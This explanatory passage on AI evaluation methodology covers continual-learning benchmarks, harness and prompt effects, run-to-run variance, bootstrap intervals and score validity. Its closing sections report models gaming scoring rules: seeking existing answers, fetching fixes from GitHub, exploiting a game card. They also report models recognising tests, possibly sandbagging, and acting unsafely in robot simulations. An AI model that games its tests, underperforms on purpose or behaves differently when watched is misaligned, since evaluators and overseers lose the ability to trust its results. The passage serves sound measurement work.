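A rising score over the 40 questions doesn't prove that the system learned, because the later questions may be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore run the same system on the same items with a reset before each one. For item *t*, the gain is

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ(stateful) − *r*ₜ(stateless).

Whatever makes an item easy or hard for that system affects both scores, so the subtraction removes it and leaves the effect of experience.

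The size of the possible gain depends on where a system starts. If its average stateless score is *b* and the maximum is *m*, even perfect use of experience can't add more than *m* − *b*, which is the system's headroom. Normalised gain is the share of the headroom that the system captures:

normalised gain = (average stateful score − *b*) / (*m* − *b*).

Here are two invented systems on a test with a maximum score of 1.

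| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless score | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Stateful score | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gain | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Headroom | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Normalised gain | 6.7% | 28.6% |

E is the stronger system with or without memory, but it learned less by either measure. The two measures can also rank systems differently. A third system that went from 0.90 to 0.95 would have a quarter of F's gain but a normalised gain of 50%. Because its headroom is small, that percentage would be sensitive to small changes in the stateless score. A stateless score of 0.92 instead of 0.90 would reduce it to 37.5%. Evaluators should report the two original scores along with any gain.

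Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 on the database questions with its experience and 0.205 without it. Its normalised gain was therefore 0.346/0.795, or 43.6%.

The published gains are less certain than their error margins suggest. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateful system five times but each stateless baseline only once, and the margins leave out random variation in the baseline. On the software repair series, the stateless totals for systems built on GPT-5.4 ranged from 8.1 to 10.0, and most of the gains on that series were no larger than the difference between those two totals.

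### Full histories and dedicated memory

The simplest way to give a model memory is to keep the full history of earlier items in its context. Asawa and colleagues compared this with several more elaborate methods. In the notepad method, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a written playbook after each item. The table below lists nine of the 12 systems tested, with their average normalised gains over the six series, the 95% margins on those gains and the cost of one full run.

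| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
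| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

The largest gain came from a full history, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple method beats dedicated memory systems. The results within each model are more mixed, so it would be safer to say that a full history is hard to beat. With Sonnet 4.6, the full history did better than the notepad. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history but had a lower overall score. On the database questions, both Claude Code and Mem0 gained more than any system with a full history.

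Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first item after each change separately from the gain on the remaining items. GPT-5.4 with a full history gained almost nothing on those first items, so nearly all of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Some systems overreacted to the latest result. In the sales series, one system forecast almost no growth for a bed frame in New York, and a year later forecast growth of about 16% a year for it.

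The other model tested was Gemini 3 Flash. In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, so these results don't cover GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or anything newer. The leaderboard's figures differ slightly from the original ones. Claude Code and the full history with Sonnet 4.6 are tied at 24.1%, and Mem0 is ahead of the full history with GPT-5.4, by 22.4% to 18.9%.

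In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Yixu Huang and Jiaqi Ma used the same six series with four models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They first tested the entries that four existing memory systems had stored, removing one at a time and comparing scores on later tasks with and without it. Between 12% and 33% of the entries made later performance worse.

Huang and Ma's own method accepts a note at once if it records something the environment has directly confirmed, such as a column name. It accepts a general rule inferred from one task only after later tasks support it. This method had the highest overall score with all four models, beating the full history each time. Huang and Ma were testing a method they had designed, so an independent repeat would be useful, but the result is evidence against the idea that dedicated memory can't help.

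### Four benchmarks from autumn 2026

Four more benchmarks appeared between September and November 2026. They all concern learning from experience, but they compare different things.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AHABENCH | Mystery puzzles, computations and a simulated vending business | The same puzzle or computation with and without earlier experience or teaching |
| Learn2Play Bench | 20 text games with hidden rules, each played 5 or 10 times | Later attempts against earlier ones |
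| Continual Learning Exam | 120 professional projects with five levels each | One submission per level against two, with feedback in between |
| Continual AutoResearch | Series of three to five machine-learning problems | The same agent with and without a reset between problems |

The AHABENCH comparison and the reset in Continual AutoResearch best isolate the effect of experience. Learn2Play Bench compares each agent with its own earlier play, so a run of easier games could look like learning. Continual Learning Exam has no reset condition and acknowledges that it would need one to measure how much knowledge kept from earlier tasks contributes.

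Its falling pass rates are also easy to misread, because an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. With two submissions per level, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 passed the first level in 86% of projects and all five levels in 23%. An agent with a constant 80% chance of passing each level would pass all five in only 33% of projects, even if it forgot nothing. At each level after the first, Opus 5 passed in 66% to 85% of the projects where it reached that level, with no steady decline.

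#### High scorers and fast learners

In Continual Learning Bench, the system with the highest overall score also had the largest gain, but in three of the newer benchmarks the top scorer was not the system that improved most. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0), while Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between its first and last attempts (25.2 points, against 23.0 for Claude). *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest after solving six earlier puzzles, but that experience had added only 2.8 points to its score. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points and was the only model with a gain clearly above zero.

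Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Of five agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest final scores when reset and was the only one whose final solutions clearly improved with experience, by 7.6 points. The other four changed by less than a point.

Part of this pattern could be an artefact. An unlucky stateless run lowers a system's baseline and raises its apparent gain, so systems with low baselines tend to show large gains even if all of them learn equally well. Several baseline runs per system would reduce the problem. Qwen's lead in Learn2Play Bench is also small compared with the noise. When Li and colleagues wiped Opus 5's memory between attempts, its score fell by 5.1 points, although the true effect of experience was zero.

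#### Gains that depend on help or on the deadline

Cheng and colleagues gave the models fewer hints with each puzzle. On average, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 50 points higher with hints than it had unaided, and 12.6 points higher once the hints were gone. A test that never removed the hints would have greatly overstated how much the model had learned to do alone.

In Qin and colleagues' experiment, all five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. The average lead was 24 points after a quarter of the 30 minutes allowed for each problem, but only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution faster or starting with a better one. Experience therefore helps more when the deadline is tight than when there is time to wait for the best answer. The smaller gains in speed (3.0 and 6.1 points for two of the agents) are uncertain because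 Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once and saw differences of up to 7 points when they repeated some.

#### Raw records, summaries and changed surroundings

Benchmark results conflict on whether agents should keep raw records or summaries. In Learn2Play Bench, complete records produced the largest improvement of the six memory methods with Kimi K3. With Opus 5, two methods that summarise lessons did as well or slightly better. Li and colleagues found that summaries can preserve mistakes, as did Huang and Ma. In a game about combining ingredients, an agent saw one combination fail and wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. The best method probably depends on how well the model draws conclusions and how carefully it checks them.

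Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned a game's rules or just a successful routine. In one version, each game repeated exactly. In the other, its characters or layout changed while the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt in the first version and 2.2 in the second. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5, and much more of what it learned seems to have carried over to the changed games.

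#### How much agents learn overall

Cheng and colleagues conclude that leading agents are not yet continual learners, which is hard to reconcile with the gains of more than 20 points in Learn2Play Bench. The tasks explain some of the difference, since replaying a game is easier than applying lessons from one mystery to another. The models also differ. AHABENCH tested models such as Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek v3.2 on its puzzles, while Li and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

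Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* suggests that newer models learn more. It measures how much better a model plays an obscure board game after eight practice games than after none. In July 2026, the differences were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 had gained 5 of a possible 21 objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3.

### Order, feedback and tests that teach

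An early item can teach a system something that helps with all the later ones, so the same items in another order may give a different gain. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested every method on the same five random orders. Cheng and colleagues rotated their seven puzzles so that each came last equally often. If the test includes a change partway through, as the database series does, the evaluator can shuffle the questions before the change separately from those after it, as Asawa and colleagues do. Continual Learning Exam uses a single fixed order, so its results could partly reflect that order.

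Feedback is necessary for learning, but it can give away the answers. In Continual Learning Exam, an agent that fails is told which category of requirement it missed, but not which requirement. It then tries the same work again, so the median improvement of 5.3 percentage points combines the effects of the feedback and the second try. Testing on a new item avoids this problem. Cheng and colleagues taught models a computation and then changed the inputs so that copying the old answer would not help. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new versions after seeing an explanation and working code, and 6% after seeing only the old answer. The 94% measures how well the model can adapt a method it was given, which is easier than finding one.

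Qin and colleagues hid the final test scores from the agents and gave well-known datasets neutral names. They also gave agents notes from unrelated problems. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, these notes improved the final results about as much as relevant ones did, so an agent that does better with notes than without them hasn't necessarily used the lessons they contain.

A live system can learn from the tests themselves. If a tester checks retention by giving it task X again, the system gets more practice at X, and the next retention score will be too high. Mirtaheri and colleagues avoid this by scoring the system on each new task before letting it learn from that task, which works when each task appears once. For repeated checks, the tester can save a snapshot of the system, including its weights, notes and files, then test a copy and delete it afterwards, so that the live system learns nothing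 from the test.

### Retesting a system that keeps changing

Six months of use can change both a system's notes and the work it does. Qin and colleagues warn that one wrong assumption left in an agent's files can affect several later tasks. The system could therefore get worse without anyone updating it.

An evaluator who has kept a snapshot can separate changes in the system from changes in its surroundings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant scores 70 in January. In June, the January snapshot scores 66 on the same questions and the current version scores 74. If repeated runs rule out chance, the snapshot's fall from 70 to 66 means that something other than the system changed, perhaps the company's database. The fairer comparison is therefore 66 with 74, which gives an estimated gain from experience of 8 points. Comparing 70 with 74 would give only 4. The evaluator should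 also give the current version some new questions, in case it has improved only at the kind of work in the old ones.

Retesting makes sense after a set number of tasks and whenever the underlying model or the working environment changes. A customer who rents a model over the internet can save its notes but usually not the model itself. If the provider replaces the model, the customer should treat the new model and the saved notes as a new system, since notes that helped the old model may not help the new one.

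The test may need to change as well. In September 2026, Epoch AI banned one card from its board game because GPT-6 Astra had found a way to use it to bypass much of the strategy. Epoch AI reran some recent models under the new rule but kept the older scores, after testing several models and finding that the ban made little difference to their results. It had also changed the instructions and the scoring since July, so the improvement between July and October was not measured on exactly the same test.

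Even a careful retest covers only a short stretch of experience. The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 items, and those in Continual AutoResearch have at most five. A gain over 40 database questions is weak evidence about how the same system will handle its 4,000th question, when its notes may be a hundred times as long and many of them may be out of date.

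## Fixing the test conditions and repeating the runs

A saved snapshot lets an evaluator test the same system twice, but the two scores are comparable only if the evaluator also runs the test in the same way. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score (in slightly simplified notation) as

*Y* = *h*(θ; *p*, *r*, *j*) + ε.

Here θ is the model's ability, *p* is the protocol (the prompts and the harness), *r* is the computing budget, *j* is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is the effect of chance. The function *h* is specific to one version of one benchmark. Costa uses the equation to keep track of assumptions and doesn't fit it to data. A change in *p*, *r* or *j* can move the score while θ stays the same.

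### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same private ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what they carry over between requests. GPT-6 Astra reasons before each move, in text that users can't see. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning, and condenses the record when it grows long, a process called compaction.

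| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

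The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 to about 80 points. The thinking budget matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator can't describe the budget's effect without naming the harness.

Each figure comes from a single run because ARC Prize's testing policy is not to average over runs. A large gap that appears at all six settings is very unlikely to be due to chance. The order of the six Provider Adapter scores may well be, because they all lie within 3.2 points, and the top score of 99.9% is probably slightly too high because it is the best of six. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all 12 of these runs cost more, so the published costs are a better guide to the budget than the policy.

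ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. Both measurements are valid. The Provider Adapter results are more useful to a customer who will use those features, and the Standard results to a firm whose own software keeps only written notes.

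The choice of test conditions can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. On best published scores, GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead, with 100% to Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72%.

A low score in the Standard harness can come from a poor fit between the model and the interface, though ARC Prize may be right that a future AGI should be able to solve the games there. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), published five weeks before the GPT-6 Astra result, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra confirm that these features can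 matter a lot.

### Harnesses built by hand

The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses contain no advice about how to play. Other harnesses include such advice, or give the model tools suited to these games. Before the launch, the *ARC-AGI-3* organisers hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, lets the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

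The organisers conclude that the model had no trouble reading the grids, since it could win with the right strategy. This follows from the 97.1%. They also conclude that success with a hand-built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games, but their example is less convincing on this point. The game with the 97.1% was not one of the three the researchers had worked on, so the harness did help with at least one game it wasn't built around. Two games picked for their contrast also can't show how often that happens, though they do show that a harness's effect on one game doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

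The organisers keep such harnesses off the official leaderboard because they don't want to measure the human intelligence that went into building them. The more game strategy an engineer writes into the harness, the more the score reflects the engineer's ability, as with a programmed system.

### Coding agents in different harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller effects on coding. They ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers use for real work: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports. Liu and Han also reran many combinations of model and harness unchanged, because you can't distinguish a harness effect from chance without reruns.

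On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness switched the outcome between pass and fail on a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%.

Some combinations did show real effects, but not always in the same direction. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks. The likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit; 34 of its attempts ended this way, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts on the affected tasks, although this could be chance (*p* = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

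Liu and Han also show how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

The harness mattered much more for GPT-6 Astra, probably because the coding harnesses all keep a running record of the work, so an agent that forgets something can reread the files. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the model has to work out hidden rules over many moves, and the Standard harness drops any reasoning it didn't write down. Liu and Han mention an earlier study in which one coding harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Changing from one well-connected harness to another often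 makes little difference, but a model can lose most of its score if the harness doesn't provide something it needs.

The harness can affect cost more than accuracy. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive of Liu and Han's harnesses cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 8%. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens overall in mini-SWE-agent because it took more steps there.

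Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found a larger difference. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose about 28,000, a ratio of roughly 40, while their success rates were 50% and 48%. Vats and Golev infer a similar ratio in expense, other things being equal. They usually aren't, because most of the tokens in a long session repeat earlier text, for which developers charge much less. In Liu and Han's study, the price of repeated input was between 3% and 29% of the full price, depending on the developer. The harnesses may also count tokens differently. Evaluators who want to compare expense should therefore report it in money.

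In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between the 642 tasks explained 32% of the variation between success and failure. The model explained 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness can still have a large effect on a particular model. With Inkling, one harness scored 5.8 to 7.5 points below the other two.

### What to fix and what to report

How strictly evaluators should fix the conditions depends on the claim they want to make. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way but lets the method of obtaining them depend on the tester's aim. Testers hold the prompts and settings constant if they want to compare models under identical conditions, and look for the conditions that suit each model best if they want to find out what it can do.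 The guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves agents mostly to other documents, though many of the same practices apply to them.

Searching for the best conditions brings back the overfitting problem, because a tester who tries 50 prompts and reports the best score has tuned the prompt to the test. The guidance therefore recommends exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of them and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These shares are rules of thumb and work badly for small benchmarks. With 50 tasks, only 10 to 15 would be left for the final score, and Liu and Han calculate that even a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. For such benchmarks, it would be better to tune on a different set of similar tasks.

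The following conditions need to be the same for every system, or the evaluator needs to report how they differed.

| Condition | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, and how many versions the tester tried for each system |
| Tools | What the system can use, including code and the internet |
| Memory | What carries over between requests and between items, and how the harness shortens it |
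| Thinking budget | The reasoning setting and all limits on tokens, steps and time |
| Attempts | How many per item, and how they become one score |
| Cost | Money per run and per solved item, including failed attempts |
| Versions | The model, its provider, the harness, the benchmark and the date |
| Human comparison | Who took part, their tools, time and pay, and who was left out |

The tools matter because an agent with internet access can look up the answer. In some of Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

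The version of the model can be hard to identify, because two providers may serve the same model with different limits on the length of its context, or one may store its numbers less precisely to save memory. The computer that runs the tasks can also affect the results. *Position* (2026), an argument for better coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs in which the resources given to each task changed the success rate of the same model in the same harness.

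The rule for combining attempts can change a score completely. If a system has probability *q* of solving an item on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

A system that succeeds 30% of the time will score 30% if it gets one attempt and 83% if it gets five and only one has to succeed. The second score is fair for a user who can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program, but misleading for someone who has to trust the first answer.

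In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every public game. If it scored below 80 on a game, they also ran Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher score. They state this rule openly, so readers can see that the 99% comes from two models and a selection rule. Even running the same model twice would have raised the total, because scores vary by chance and the rule keeps the higher one.

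### Conditions for people

A comparison with people needs the same care, because people's scores also depend on the test conditions. Costa recommends stating who the participants were and their level of expertise, matching their tools and time to the AI's, keeping repeated observations and recording any exclusions.

ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI the same procedure as far as possible. But in ARC-AGI-3, people were limited to 30 minutes per game, while AI systems were limited to a number of actions. The organisers counted a session as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. They also removed participants who rushed through the games without much effort. These exclusions are sensible for finding out whether people can solve the games, but they make people look better in a comparison with AI, as does leaving failed levels out of the baseline.

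ARC Prize's Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses both differ somewhat from the conditions people had. People can remember their unwritten thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter is closer to human conditions in that respect. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, which let it run code. In a maze game, the model wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and moving guards. People had no such tools, and ARC Prize rightly treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

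### Chance in the attempts and in the choice of questions

Even under fixed conditions, chance affects a score in three ways. Training the same network from two random starting points produces two different systems. A benchmark contains only some of the questions that would have served equally well. And a system may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

A claim about one released model doesn't need further training runs, because every customer will use the same trained model. The evaluator only has to allow for chance in the model's attempts and, if the claim extends beyond the questions tested, in the choice of questions. A claim that one learning method is better than another requires several training runs of each, since any single run may have been lucky.

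Repeated runs of the same test can produce noticeably different scores. Liu and Han cite a study that ran each combination of model and harness ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. One reason is that providers process many users' requests together, which can slightly change the calculations.

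Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) deal with the other two kinds of chance in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish two measures that often go by the same name. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind the benchmark could have included.

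The simplest case shows why they need different error margins. Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions and the system attempts each one *k* times. Let *V* be the variance between questions in the system's chance of success, and let *W* be the average variance between attempts at the same question. The standard error is then

- √(*W*/*nk*) for benchmark accuracy
- √(*V*/*n* + *W*/*nk*) for generalized accuracy

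Two invented systems, G and H, both average 70% on 100 questions. G always solves the same 70 and fails the other 30. H has a 70% chance of solving each question. The table gives approximate 95% margins in percentage points.

| | Benchmark accuracy, 1 attempt | Benchmark accuracy, 10 attempts | Generalized accuracy, 1 attempt | Generalized accuracy, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System G | 0 | 0 | ±9 | ±9 |
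| System H | ±9 | ±3 | ±9 | ±3 |

Repeating the test makes H's score more precise, but not G's. The only way to learn more about G's generalized accuracy is to add questions.

Real tasks differ in this way too. NIST's *New Report* compares two tasks, answering questions about small tables and judging logical arguments, on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. The models' results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. Extra attempts would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

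Keller and colleagues estimate these quantities with a generalized linear mixed model, which fits an ability for each system and a difficulty for each question at the same time. In their tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, the method often gave narrower margins than simple averaging, but it required more assumptions. It also can't correct for a badly chosen benchmark, because a margin for generalized accuracy is meaningful only if the questions are a reasonable sample of some larger set. Benchmark writers seldom draw their questions at random.

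### Chance in training

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into variation between training runs early. Every run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and its random choices during practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated creature run, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard test found a significant difference between the two averages (*p* = 0.0016), though both groups had used the same method. At the time, papers often averaged five runs or fewer, and some reported only their best few.

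In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined the problem on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent about two hours of practice on each of 26 Atari games, as much as the human player DQN was compared with had. Papers usually compared methods by their median score over the games, using only a few runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained several of the methods 100 times per game and found that medians based on a few runs varied enough to account for many of the reported improvements.

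They recommended a different average, the interquartile mean. The evaluator ranks the normalised scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. One extremely high score can't dominate this average as it can an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean also uses more of the data than the median, which wouldn't change if a method's scores on nearly half the games fell to zero. But it ignores the worst quarter of the results, so it is the wrong summary for anyone who worries about occasional complete failures.

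Agarwal and colleagues also recommended reporting a bootstrap interval. To calculate one, the evaluator draws runs at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. The evaluator averages the new set, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. For Atari 100k, they redraw the runs separately within each game and keep the 26 games fixed. Their interval therefore covers chance in training but not in the choice of games, much as a margin of error for benchmark accuracy leaves out the choice of questions.

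Hardly anyone can afford to train one of the largest language models twice. Comparing two such models, each trained once, can show which model is better, but it is weak evidence about which training method is better. Researchers can repeat runs with smaller models if they assume that the result will hold at full size.

### A lead that came from one lucky run

Suppose a team trains five systems with an old method and five with a new one, then tests all ten on the same task. The scores in this example are invented.

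| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Mean of the middle three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| New method | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 81 | 55 | 49 |

The new method leads by 5 points on the mean, but the whole lead comes from the run that scored 81. Its other four runs average 48.5. With only five runs, a common way to calculate the interquartile mean is to drop the highest and lowest scores, which puts the old method ahead by a point.

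To estimate the uncertainty, the team uses a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws five scores at random from each row, allowing repeats, and subtracts the old method's mean from the new one's. About a third of the new method's samples leave out the 81, and the new method then usually has the lower mean. Other samples include the 81 two or three times, and the new method seems far ahead. The middle 95% of the differences runs from about −3 to 18 points, so these ten runs don't establish which method has the higher average. This interval is probably too narrow, because five runs are too few to show reliably how the scores vary. A standard *t* interval, which makes the doubtful assumption that scores follow a bell curve, runs from about −13 to 23.

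The team shouldn't just throw the 81 away. If it isn't a mistake, the new method may occasionally find a much better solution, which would matter to a developer who can train five systems and release the best. The team can find out by training more systems. If one run in five really turned out this well, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing no such result in 20 further runs.

If the developer releases the system that scored 81, its customers need to know whether it scores about 81 again on repeated attempts and on new questions of the same kind, particularly because the developer picked it for its high score. They don't need to know how the other four turned out.

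## Checking that the score reflects the intended ability

If the system that scored 81 gets about 81 again on new questions of the same kind, its score is reliable, but that doesn't show which ability produced it. A tester who doubts a programmed system's score can read the code to see how it does the task, whereas nobody wrote a learning system's method. Training reinforces whatever raises the score on the practice material, which may be the intended ability or something that merely correlates with it.

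A high score can mislead if the system used accidental cues in the questions, exploited the scoring rule, or recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result. Each of these problems needs its own check.

### Accidental cues

Some features of a test can help a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by McCoy and colleagues that language models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text. A model could therefore score higher on a test whose answers are common phrases than on an equally hard test whose answers are unusual ones.

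An exam written for people can be a poor test of a model's ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well the model would handle larger numbers.

To check whether a system relies on a cue, the tester changes the cue and leaves the rest of the task alone, for instance by reordering the options, rewording the question or replacing the numbers. A fall in the score suggests that it does, provided that the new version is no harder. This check can only detect cues that the tester has thought of.

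### Exploiting the scoring rule

A scoring rule is a proxy for what the tester wants, and a system may satisfy the rule without doing what the tester wants. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) links this to Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For learning systems, the problem can begin in training, because developers often reward coding models for passing automatic tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems.

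*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between a program's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. It sets 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads a common data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and some visible tests, each checking one feature on its own. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. A program that passed 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 35 points. The gap grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size.

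*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as exploitation because an agent that followed the specification could have passed both sets of tests. This seems too strong, since honest programmers also write features that work alone but fail together, and a longer program gives them more chances to do so. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality, but a weaker measure of how much the agent gamed them.

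### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. On a test of ability, it may also underperform on purpose. A tester who suspects that a model recognised the test therefore can't assume that the score is too high.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web, and got around the test using the reasoning ability the test was supposed to measure. It also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model mentioned that it might be being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one safety evaluation.

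The more recent *SayDo* (2026) tests how safely models control robots. Among episodes with a hazardous task and readable reasoning, the model seemed from its reasoning to suspect a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of those where it didn't.

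If suspicion made the model more careful, the test underestimates how often it would act unsafely in real use. But an obvious hazard could both arouse suspicion and discourage the action, so the difference doesn't prove that suspicion caused it. In one episode, the model noted that it was in a simulated test where the correct response might be to refuse, but carried out the instruction.

Experiments on whether thoughts about being in a test cause a model to behave differently have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one, by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often a model acted covertly. In another, by Knecht and colleagues, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers of open models.

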